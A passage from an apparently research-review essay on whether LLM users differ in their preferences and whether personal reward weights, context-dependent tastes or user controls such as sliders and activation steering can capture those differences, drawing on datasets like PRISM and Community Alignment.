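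Other people are not a perfect substitute for the user either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found only moderate agreement among trained annotators judging personalised responses, and a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and human ratings. It argues that users should ideally judge the responses personalised for them.

### Why people may differ even if profiles don't help

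People may still differ despite these null results, because held-out accuracy measures only how often a model picks the response a rater preferred. It can miss differences in how strongly people hold the same preference. If two raters both like longer responses but one likes them more strongly, personal weights would give better probabilities for their choices. But on pairs that differ only in length, those weights would predict the same choices as the average weight.

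Even perfectly known personal weights add little accuracy on features where most users agree. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of Arena users prefer shorter responses, most of them only slightly. If two responses differ only in length, by one standard deviation, knowing every user's exact weight would raise accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points. Users are almost evenly divided on emoji, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 15 points there, if all of the estimated spread in users' weights reflects lasting tastes.

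In practice, researchers have to estimate the weights. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a weight between people, the population average misses a person's true weight by a squared error of $s^2$ on average. A personal estimate from $n$ comparisons has a squared error of roughly $1/(0.24n)$, assuming that the responses in each pair differ by one unit of the feature and that the person picks the likelier one about 60% of the time. The personal estimate is more accurate only if

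$$n > \frac{1}{0.24\,s^2}$$

This takes about 46 comparisons if the spread is 0.30, which is Fradkin and colleagues' estimate for length, and more than 400 if the spread is 0.10. Pulling personal estimates towards the average, as Eldagla and colleagues' penalty does, prevents most of the harm from noisy estimates, but when data are scarce it also removes most of what is personal in them. This would explain why profiles based on five or ten comparisons predicted choices slightly worse than the population average did, and why PRISM can contain lasting differences in taste that barely improve prediction.

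Estimating fewer weights should help, which may be why Movva and colleagues gained a little on Community Alignment by personalising only the weight on prose. But such gains can be tiny. On PRISM, people's comments about length and formatting added 0.13 points.

The choice of reward model also matters. Eldagla and colleagues used one frozen embedding, which may poorly represent the features that divide people, and computed rewards as weighted sums of its values. Under such a model, a person who wants a medium length, or who wants brevity only in answers about code, may appear to have no length preference. PAL's flat result on real Reddit summaries may have a similar cause. *PRISM-X* avoids both restrictions and still found only a small advantage for personal profiles, so these restrictions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. No method can detect a preference if the available responses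 hardly differ in the relevant way.

The results do count against the stronger claim that a handful of ordinary comparisons can place someone on a few axes and predict their choices noticeably better than the population average does. This works for simulated raters, but nothing close to that success has appeared in real data with a strong pooled baseline. A better test would repeat *PRISM-X* with many more ratings from each person, and have participants compare responses from the same model written for their own profile, for a stranger's profile and for the average user.

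## Do the responses on offer hide differences between people?

A preference dataset can reveal a taste only if it includes responses that differ in the relevant trait. Suppose Eva has a weight of +2 on religious tone and Finn has a weight of −2, while both have +1 on length. If two responses differ only in that one is a unit more religious, Eva picks the religious one with probability 0.88 and Finn with probability 0.12. But if every pair in the dataset differs only by one unit of length, both pick the longer response with probability 0.73. No number of such comparisons could distinguish Eva from Finn, because the model multiplies their weights on religious tone by a difference of zero.

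Statisticians call this restriction of range, a term that usually refers to a narrow sample of people. For example, height is a poor predictor of who scores most in a professional basketball league, because nearly all the players are tall. A narrow set of responses hides differences between people's preferences in much the same way.

Even partly restricting how much responses vary can change how many dimensions a researcher finds. Suppose tastes for length and for religious tone are unrelated and vary equally between raters. If the responses also vary equally in both, each taste accounts for half of the differences between raters' judgments. If the responses vary only a fifth as much in religious tone as in length, length accounts for 96%. A scree plot would then show one strong axis and a negligible second one, even though the raters are the same. Personal weights also become harder to estimate.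 If these weights have a spread of 0.30 between people, a personal estimate beats the population average after about 46 comparisons when the responses differ by one unit, but only after more than 1,100 when they differ by a fifth of a unit.

### How similar are models' responses?

Most preference datasets use responses written by language models, and these responses tend to resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 responses per request from each, and measured similarity by comparing embeddings. A model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas responses to randomly paired requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared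 it to a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), embeddings exaggerate this sameness. The paper compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that their responses have similar content but different wording. The responses also differ a good deal in length and in how they open and close. From 2024 to 2026, differences in length between models grew by 31.5%, while the distance between their embeddings shrank by 10%. Raters comparing ordinary model responses therefore probably have more opportunity to show their preferences about length than about content.

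Preference training itself can make responses more alike. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the problem to the way training balances reward against staying close to the original model. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the original model is equally likely to write either. The Bradley–Terry model gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model's odds of writing A are

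$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{0.41/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, which Imai and colleagues describe as a common default, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. If researchers use this model to write responses for a new dataset, raters who prefer B will rarely see it.

People disagree even about similar responses. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of responses in part of their data, and the votes were often split. But some raters may have had no real preference, especially when the responses were nearly the same.

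### Fifteen thousand people and two dimensions of values

Zhang and colleagues tested whether model responses cover what people want. Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, they ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The survey used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived by factor analysis from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which place less weight on these and more on reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities, environmental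 protection and a say in public decisions.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses: two that represented opposite ends of one dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over their choices.

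In every country, the scores were widely spread around a single peak near "balanced". The distributions were similar across countries, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political. Dimensions that separate people in a survey about God and abortion may therefore work differently when people choose between chatbot responses.

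The researchers also asked 21 models to answer the same prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers. In English, nearly all scored on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. The models' English responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting as a match anyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

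The 41% probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, but a person's score averages only a few choices. The researchers also left out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. This leaves a typical American with five or six choices, or about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would have an expected score of 0.5, but with three choices their actual score would often be well above or below that. If everyone picked at random, and the lowest model score on each dimension were 0.5, about 40% of people would count as matched.

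People surely did not all choose at random, but the wide spread in their scores doesn't show how much of the difference between them would last. The single peak is also weaker evidence against distinct types of people than it seems, because with three choices per person, the scores of two groups could easily overlap and form one peak.

The analysis excludes the default response because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two responses of that kind to choose from. Including it shifts scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. Still, most Americans' choices were the kind of response that models already give.

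### Asking for different responses

The survey's evidence about the models is stronger than its evidence about people. Researchers usually generate each response independently. On the survey's prompts, sets of four responses generated this way included a response expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. The 15% is what we would expect if each response had a 4% chance of being traditional. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably raise either percentage.

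Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

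For example, four independent GPT-4o responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With negatively correlated sampling, one response suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed working on it for just five minutes, and the fourth said that slowing down for a conversation was valuable in itself.

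To test whether this helps a model learn preferences, the researchers generated new responses to PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o choose the one that best expressed a particular value, and trained models on these choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's responses to express the value better than the original model's, so 50% means training had no effect. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, which makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable.

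| Preferred value | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's own responses, from 21 models | Negatively correlated responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers tested every combination of four training or prompting methods, two models and the four values, 32 in all. Negatively correlated responses did better than PRISM's own in 31 of them. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model whose prompt included examples of survival-oriented responses.

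This is good evidence that the responses in PRISM hide some tastes. GPT-4o applied the same standard to thousands of prompts, far more than any PRISM participant judged, yet its preferences were still hard to learn from the original responses. When several responses expressed the value equally well, the choice between them was arbitrary, so the model learned little from it. Real raters would be less consistent, so their preferences would be even harder to learn.

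PRISM still shows some differences between people. Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, but had different preferences.

### Would other dimensions have worked too?

Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions before the main survey. The survey can therefore show that people's choices vary along them, but not that two are enough to describe how people's preferences differ. They deliberately varied the responses to each prompt along only one dimension, so a participant with strong views on another quality, such as humour or directness, had little chance to express them.

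Zhang and colleagues looked for other dimensions in an earlier study. About 200 people in each country judged responses that varied along the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, gender roles, and individualism versus collectivism. Participants could describe a better response if they liked none of those on offer, and they wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these texts by the values they expressed, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out. This is a reasonable way to choose dimensions for a survey, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed others. They describe the dimensions as a test case to show that existing datasets fail to capture even very broad differences in values.

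However, if researchers widen the range by making responses differ sharply in religious tone, religious taste will account for more of the disagreement than it would in everyday use. The number of dimensions a study finds therefore depends on the mix of responses it uses. A company that wants to know which settings would help its users needs to include both the model's default responses and the range of others it could plausibly give.

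### Why personal weights still don't help

The similarity of the responses can't fully explain why personal weights fail to improve predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights even on Community Alignment, where most responses come from negatively correlated sampling, which is meant to make them differ.

The survey and this null result are compatible if much of the spread in the survey comes from chance, or if people have lasting differences in values that matter in only a few comparisons. The survey set traditional responses directly against secular ones, whereas the dataset's responses differ in many ways, depending on the prompt. The dataset also has fewer choices than pairs, because picking one of four responses gives three pairs. The median of 225 pairs per annotator in this analysis therefore probably represents about 75 choices. If one choice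 in five involved traditional values, only about 15 would be evidence of an annotator's taste for them.

The embedding may also represent traditional values too poorly for personal weights to capture them. Eldagla and colleagues recovered artificial preferences from PRISM, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because those preferences followed random directions or concerned confidence and fluency.

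Two other studies seem to find more variation in preferences when the material is more diverse, but neither is conclusive. In one, Imai and colleagues estimated how much the strength of preferences varies in three datasets. The variation was generally greatest in Community Alignment and smallest in HH-RLHF, which has fewer annotators and a narrower focus. However, their model doesn't include who made each choice, so the extra variation could come from the prompts and responses as easily as from the people.

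Li and colleagues designed *PluriHarms* to cover the full range of harm judgments. They found that aligning a model to an individual's ratings worked better than aligning it to averaged ratings. This is evidence that people differ, but some of the benefit may come from learning how strictly each person scores, which would not help predict which of two responses that person prefers.

### Limits on length, topics and raters

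Kirk and colleagues limited PRISM's responses to 50 words, partly to avoid tiring participants. This leaves little room for headings, worked examples or several points of view. People who differ over whether an answer should explore both sides of an issue may prefer the same response when neither has space to do so. For the Community Alignment survey, researchers similarly asked for responses of two or three sentences.

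PRISM also narrows the choice as a conversation continues. After the opening prompt, participants compare two responses from the model they rated highest. These two are more alike in style and content than the opening responses, and their scores are closer together. These later comparisons make up about 70% of the times participants rated responses. People may also judge less consistently when responses differ only slightly. In the ten-person retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones.

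The choice of topics can also hide differences. For the Community Alignment prompts that many people judged, the researchers told the model to avoid politics, health, human rights, misinformation and some other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the same responses. The part of the dataset best suited to comparing people therefore leaves out some of the subjects they are most likely to disagree about.

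Finally, datasets can restrict the range of people. Community Alignment's annotators needed to know some English to read the instructions, and people over 55 often struggled with the software. About 77% of the American annotators had completed post-secondary education, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The researchers released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. However, annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions, while the workers who rated Reddit summaries had to follow strict rules.

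## Do a person's preferences change from one request to another?

Someone may want brief code, long explanations and no jokes in answers about illness. A profile with one weight on length and one on humour can't represent this, because it applies the same weights to every request. This is the best argument that preferences have many dimensions. If people's tastes change with the request, and change differently for each person, a few numbers per person will miss most of the differences between people.

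### A separate weight for each kind of request

To allow for such tastes, we can split rater $u$'s weight on feature $k$, for requests of kind $c$, into four parts:

$$w_{u,k,c} = \bar{w}_k + s_{k,c} + \delta_{u,k} + \gamma_{u,k,c}$$

As before, $\bar{w}_k$ is the average weight and $\delta_{u,k}$ is the person's deviation from it. Both apply to all requests. The new terms are $s_{k,c}$, a shift that everyone shares for this kind of request, and $\gamma_{u,k,c}$, a shift that applies only when this person makes this kind of request. The argument for many dimensions depends on $\gamma$.

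Suppose Gita and Hugo have these weights on length:

| | Code | Explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Hugo | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

If one response is a unit longer than the other, Gita picks the longer one with probability 0.27 when she asked for code and 0.88 when she asked for an explanation. Hugo's probabilities are 0.73 and 0.50. They disagree strongly about code, but a fixed profile would give them the same weight on length and so would not distinguish them.

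If a person's weights on five features differ across 20 kinds of request, that person has 100 weights instead of five. The datasets that researchers have used to look for personal weights contain roughly 15 to 225 comparisons per person. Spread evenly, that is from less than one to about 11 comparisons for each kind of request. Beating the population average takes about 46 comparisons for a weight with a spread of 0.30, so doing it for all 20 kinds of request would take over 900.

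However, a hundred weights may not require a hundred dimensions. Gita and Hugo differ along a single axis, from "brief code, long explanations" to the reverse. A low-rank reward model could learn that axis because its shared functions take both the prompt and the response as input. The number of dimensions becomes large only if people's preferences on different kinds of request are mostly unrelated, so that knowing how Gita likes her code barely helps predict how she likes her recipes or medical advice.

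### How such tastes could go unnoticed

Suppose each person's length weight varies independently across 20 kinds of request, with a spread of 0.30 between people within each kind. Averaging over the 20 kinds cancels most of this variation, so the spread in people's overall length weights is only $0.30/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.07. A researcher who fits one length weight per person would conclude that people hardly differ on length, although they differ a good deal within each kind of request.

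Testing a method on held-out choices would not reveal that it had mistaken topic-specific preferences for random error. If the method is trained on someone's questions about cooking and tested on their questions about tax, preferences specific to cooking look like random error, even though the person might be very consistent if asked to judge the same pair of responses twice. The two are particularly hard to distinguish in PRISM because participants had about six conversations each, usually on different subjects, so the data rarely show how a person judges the same kind of request twice.

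The weak results for personal profiles are therefore as compatible with rich personal tastes as with there being little to find. The first explanation predicts that every available method will fail, so it needs some independent evidence.

### Shifts that everyone shares

On average, people weigh the qualities of a response differently depending on the request. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM conversations about controversial topics with those in which participants could talk about anything. On controversial topics, the penalty for refusal or disclaimer language was 1.18 rating points smaller and the reward for relevance was 1.43 points smaller, while length mattered more. These differences are more than half of the average penalty for refusals and more than a third of the average reward for relevance. People may well find it more acceptable for a model to say it has no opinion on abortion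 than to say it has none on where to go on holiday.

All of these changes belong to $s_{k,c}$. They describe how the average participant responds to different requests, so a model could learn them without knowing who is asking.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, built a mixture model around this kind of shift. Like Wang and colleagues' model, it has K reward functions whose weights depend on the prompt, but it averages the probabilities they imply instead of the rewards:

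$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

In MiCRo, each choice can come from a different group, unlike in the mixture models used to sort raters into types. A small network computes the probability $\pi_k(x)$ of each group $k$ from the prompt $x$. Training penalizes the network for putting all the weight on one group's reward function for every prompt.

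The researchers trained the model on two datasets with separate ratings for qualities such as verbosity, humour and scientific rigour. They turned each rating into a choice, so response A might beat B for humour but lose to it for rigour. They then mixed the choices without labels, so the model had to learn that they reflected several standards. For each of 14 qualities, the researchers picked the reward function that predicted it best. Average accuracy was 92.1% on one dataset and 81.1% on the other, relative improvements of 5.5% and 1.1% over a mixture whose weights ignored the prompt.

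Next, they added the desired quality to the prompt and retrained the network that sets the weights, using 50 examples per quality. The update rule gives more weight to functions that predicted the choice well. If two functions start with equal weight and give the chosen response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights (at a temperature of 1) are 0.75 and 0.25. After this training, the model was right 82.2% and 78.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% and 76.0% for the mixture with fixed weights.

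MiCRo therefore helps a model apply the right standard to a request, but its "preferences" are labels for qualities, and the data do not identify raters. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests simulate users with explicit, partly synthetic instructions. The results are evidence that a reward model should take close account of the prompt, but they do not show whether Gita and Hugo would judge the same answer differently.

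### Do the shifts differ from person to person?

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to estimate both how much weights differ between people and how much one person's weights vary between conversations, which provides first, indirect evidence on this question. The table uses their scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the correlation we would expect between a person's true weights in two different conversations.

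| Feature of the response | Spread between people | Spread between one person's conversations | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

These estimates suggest that a person's preference for lists carries over fully from one conversation to the next, their preference for length carries over by about half, and the weight they give to relevance depends entirely on the conversation. A fixed profile of the person would therefore work for lists but be useless for relevance.

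The spread between conversations is an upper limit on how much personal tastes vary by request, because it also has other sources. Some of it comes from shifts that everybody shares, such as wanting more detail in a recipe than in a greeting. Some may come from mood or fatigue. Each conversation also starts with at most four responses, so a person who rejects the longest one because it contains a mistake will seem to dislike length. Separating these sources would require several people to judge the same responses and each person to judge several requests of the same kind, and PRISM has neither kind of data.

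### Readers of fiction

Tastes in creative writing may be more complicated, since a reader might love long descriptions in fantasy and hate them in a thriller. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each choose between passages in 100 pairs. The passages, typically 150 words, came from old and modern novels, poems, online stories and language models. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance. If readers chose the first passage as often as the second overall, two readers would agree about 57% of the time.

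A model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, while a similar model trained on majority choices predicted 67.7% of other majority choices. The difference is not a fair measure of the benefit from personal data, because the models had different targets and the way the researchers chose their results favours the personal models. They tested each model after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best result. Each test of a personal model used only ten choices, so if ten versions had guessed independently, the best would have been right 74% of the time on average. Each test of the majority model used 200 choices, so the best of ten guessing versions would have been right only about 55% of the time. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, which limits the benefit from picking the best, but the 75.8% must still be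 somewhat too high.

Simpler models give more cautious estimates. Logistic regression on a reader's own choices was right about 62% of the time, and the researchers did not pick the best of several versions. A second model, trained on other people's choices, predicted a new reader's weights from survey answers about reading habits and was right 63.4% of the time. The researchers used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the second model, so its figure may be slightly too high, but each test covered hundreds of choices, which leaves less room for luck. In this comparison, 90 of a reader's own choices were about as useful as what the second model had learned from everyone else.

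Chung and colleagues suggest that the direction of a reader's preference may change with the text, because flexible models predicted choices better than weighted sums did. However, they selected the flexible models' results by test accuracy and did not do the same for the weighted sums, which may explain some or all of the difference.

They also had a language model score the passages on 13 concepts, including suspense, dialogue and vivid imagery, and estimated each reader's weights on them. Clustering these weights gave ten groups. The largest had 21 readers with mild tastes, while another had a single reader who very strongly liked dialogue. Such outliers could have unusual tastes, or their estimates could be far off by chance, since 13 weights were estimated from 100 choices.

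In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets, covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories in total. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment, and fitted a separate model to each reader. They found two profiles of reader. Most ordinary readers gave more importance to readability and the complexity of the language, while most experts gave more importance to themes, rhetoric and emotional development.

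Ordinary readers and experts had judged different stories, though. A feature that varied widely in one collection could seem important to its readers and unimportant to other readers, even if they all had the same taste. The measure of importance also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a reader who loves long sentences from one who hates them. To learn whether a reader's weights change with the material, the researchers would have needed the same reader to judge stories from at least two collections.

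In a smaller study, seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories written by language models. The two stories in each pair shared a premise. The students picked a winner on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and authenticity, and then overall, making 2,520 judgments. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070, again close to chance, and 53.8% raw agreement. An earlier study using the same scale found an alpha of about 0.72 on stories that differed much more in quality.

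The readers differed in at least one consistent way. Each pair contained one story from a newer "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and one from another model. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80.0% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. If all seven readers had shared the average preference of 55.2%, chance would typically have produced rates between about 46% and 64%. The differences held across many premises, so they are better evidence for general preferences than for preferences that change with the request.

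The readers also seemed to weigh the five aspects differently. Two relied more on engagement and authenticity, and two others gave some weight to nearly everything. Two clustering analyses grouped the same readers together, but both used the same judgments, and no reader judged any pair of stories twice. The readers also disagreed about the aspects themselves, agreeing on which story was more empathetic only 59% of the time. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about what is in a story rather than how much it matters. A model with shared features and personal weights cannot represent disagreement about what is in a story.

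### How an assistant should behave

Context may matter even more when a model acts for its user. A person might let an assistant reschedule meetings without asking, but want to approve every message to their family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, a test of whether assistants can learn such preferences. It covers 14 aspects of behaviour, including tone, how much the assistant explains and how freely it acts. For each aspect, a user has one setting for work and another for personal life. Five of these 28 settings change during four simulated months.

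Even in a benchmark built to test context, most preferences carry over between work and personal life. The benchmark has four users and 14 aspects of behaviour, which makes 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the user wants different things in the two contexts. If we ignore changes over time, a fixed profile for each user, with one setting per aspect, could therefore match 94 of the 112 preferences across both contexts, or 84%.

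The researchers based the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so these figures are not evidence about real people. A language model extracted most of the preferences from the scripts, and the researchers filled in the ones for which there was no usable evidence. The benchmark is more informative about what language models can learn. An assistant with a memory stored in files chose the right setting more often, but it also applied preferences from one part of a user's life to the other.

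*CUPID* (2025) found similar difficulties when ten language models tried to infer a user's relevant preference from earlier conversations. The conversations link preferences to the people, activities and tools involved in a request, and, as *PairPref* (2026) points out, the same user can have conflicting preferences in contrasting contexts. All ten models had a precision below 50%, meaning that most of what they inferred was wrong, and a recall below 65%. If real preferences have this structure, current models will often miss the relevant one even when the history contains the evidence.

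### Could one model that reads the prompt be enough?

A sceptic can argue that preferences depend on context but that explaining this doesn't require personal dimensions. Almost nobody who asks about a cancer diagnosis wants a joke, and most people who ask for a quick fix to their code want a short answer. One reward model trained on everybody's choices can learn both patterns. On this view, variation that looks personal often arises because people ask for different things, which a good model can infer from their requests.

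The evidence so far favours this reply. The most clearly measured shifts are averages over many people, and on PRISM a more flexible shared model improved predictions far more than any personal information did. The wording of a request can also reveal what a person wants. If Gita writes "just the code, please", the model can give her a short answer without knowing anything else about her.

But the reply does not cover cases in which Gita and Hugo enter the same prompt and want different answers. No shared model can satisfy both with one response. None of these studies was designed to determine how common such cases are, or whether the same people want the same things the next time they ask.

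### An experiment that would separate the two views

Suppose 200 people each compare pairs of responses to three kinds of request, such as code, explanations and worries about health. The responses vary independently in length, hedging and humour. Each person judges 40 pairs for each kind of request, then another 40 for each kind a month later, with new prompts. That makes 240 judgments per person, about as many as the typical annotator has in Eldagla and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment.

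The researcher estimates every person's length weight separately for each kind of request and each session, then subtracts the average weight for that kind. This removes the shifts that everyone shares. The important result is how well the remaining deviations from the first session match those from the second. If the true deviations have a spread of 0.30 and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of length, sampling error limits the correlation to about 0.46. The views then predict the following:

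| What people are like | Correlation for the same kind of request | Correlation between different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Only shared shifts | 0 | 0 |
| One lasting length weight per person | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A separate lasting taste for each kind | 0.46 | 0 |

With 200 people, the standard error of each correlation would be at most 0.07, so the experiment could distinguish these cases even though the estimates for each person would be rough. The result will probably be a mixture of them. For example, if all the variation between one person's conversations in PRISM came from lasting preferences that apply only to particular kinds of request, the correlation between different kinds would be about half the correlation for the same kind.

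If people's weights for code and explanations were negatively correlated, many people would resemble Gita or Hugo, which would add only one axis. To count the axes more generally, the researcher could apply a factor model to the nine weights estimated for each person, one for each pairing of a feature with a kind of request. If two or three axes reproduced most of the reliable variation, a short profile could still describe people whose tastes change with the request. If the nine weights were largely unrelated, each new kind of request would probably add dimensions.

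## What can a handful of controls do for a model's users?

A control is worth building if users want different responses and the model can produce them without changing much else. The differences between users limit how much a control can help, and this limit is easy to calculate for a single choice.

### The most that personal choice can gain

Suppose a model can give response A or response B to a request, and a share $p$ of users prefer A. If everyone gets the same response, the more popular one satisfies a share $\max(p, 1-p)$ of users. A control that gives each user the response they prefer would also satisfy the minority, so a control can add at most the minority's share. That is 50 percentage points when users are evenly split and 9 points when 91% prefer the same response.

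*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives the example of users who split 51/49 between two responses. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while choosing at random in those proportions leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. With a 70/30 split, random choice satisfies 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of users on average, compared with 70% for always giving the majority's choice.

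People also waver, which lowers the limit. If $z_u$ is the probability that user $u$ picks A, and $\bar{z}$ is its average over users, the largest possible gain is

$$\text{average of } \max(z_u, 1-z_u) \;-\; \max(\bar{z}, 1-\bar{z})$$

For a population of Anas and Bens choosing between a longer and a shorter response, this is 73% − 50% = 23 points instead of 50. By the earlier calculation for Arena, knowing everyone's weights perfectly would add about 15 points on emoji and less than one point on length.

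No company has perfect knowledge. Suppose a profile correctly identifies which response a user prefers with probability $q$, and the user picks the preferred response with probability $s$. If A is the majority's choice, following the profile instead of giving everyone A changes the share of satisfied users by

$$\text{gain} = (2s-1)(q-p)$$

The profile helps only if it is right more often than the majority's choice. The table shows the gain in points for users who are perfectly consistent ($s = 1$).

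| Share preferring A | Profile right 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10 | +25 | +40 |
| 70% | −10 | +5 | +20 |
| 91% | −31 | −16 | −1 |

If users waver as much as Ana and Ben do, each figure shrinks by more than half. A sensible designer would ignore the profile wherever the table shows a loss, so the gain there would be zero. A profile that included a confidence level could still help a little, because the model could depart from A only when there was strong evidence that a user had a different taste.

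Settings that users change themselves avoid much of this problem. Someone who selects fewer emoji in a menu presumably wants fewer, and everyone else keeps the default. But if only one in ten of the people who would benefit opens the menu, the company loses 90% of the possible gain.

The calculation also assumes the model has only two responses to choose from. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, average approval was about 0.75 when people got the response that took their own side. That was 0.14 higher than when everyone got the same one-sided response, but only 0.06 higher than when everyone got the balanced one, so a good compromise can capture much of the gain from personal choice.

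### Five ways to build a control

The simplest control turns a setting into an instruction to the model. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave 60 people eight sliders for a chatbot's personality, with names such as Vibrancy and Subservience. Each slider had five points, and the researchers wrote a description of the behaviour for each one. Their system added the current settings to the prompt with every message. Similarly, in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, an output style modifies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

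Other controls require training. In one method from before 2025, people or a language model label each training response with attribute levels, such as 2 out of 4 for length and 4 out of 4 for humour. The labels come before the response in the training data, so the model learns to write text that matches them. Users can then choose the labels they want. But if nearly all the funny responses in the data are long, the model has few examples of short, funny responses to learn from.

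Another older method trains several copies of one model, each with a different reward, and then averages their parameters. If one copy is tuned for warmth and another for conciseness, the slider sets $\lambda$ in

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{warm}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{concise}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for all of a model's parameters. Moving the slider requires no further training. However, a point halfway between two sets of parameters does not necessarily produce behaviour halfway between the two copies, and averaging works poorly if the copies have drifted far apart.

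A company can also choose among a model's responses without changing the model. The model generates several candidates, a reward model scores them with the user's personal weights, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose three candidates have lengths of 3, 1 and 4 units, and only the third contains a unit of hedging. With Ana's weights (+1 on length, −2 on hedging), they score 3, 1 and 2, so Ana gets the first. With Ben's (−1 and −2), they score −3, −1 and −6, so Ben gets the second. This method takes more computing time, and it fails if the candidates are all alike, as model responses often are.

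Finally, a control can change the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To build one for warmth, a researcher compares warm and neutral responses to the same requests, as for the concept directions described earlier, but averages the differences between their activations at one layer of the network. The result is a direction $v$. While the model writes, the control adds a multiple of this direction to the activations $x$:

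$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ should make the responses warmer, and a negative $\alpha$ should make them colder. When the direction represents a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, researchers call it a persona vector. A sparse autoencoder can also supply directions, one for each feature.

### Overshooting and side effects

A good control changes the requested attribute by the right amount and leaves the others unchanged. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested both by having language models rewrite 64 texts, each in 32 ways. They used formulas to score every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Their requests covered these scales evenly and so included unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter.

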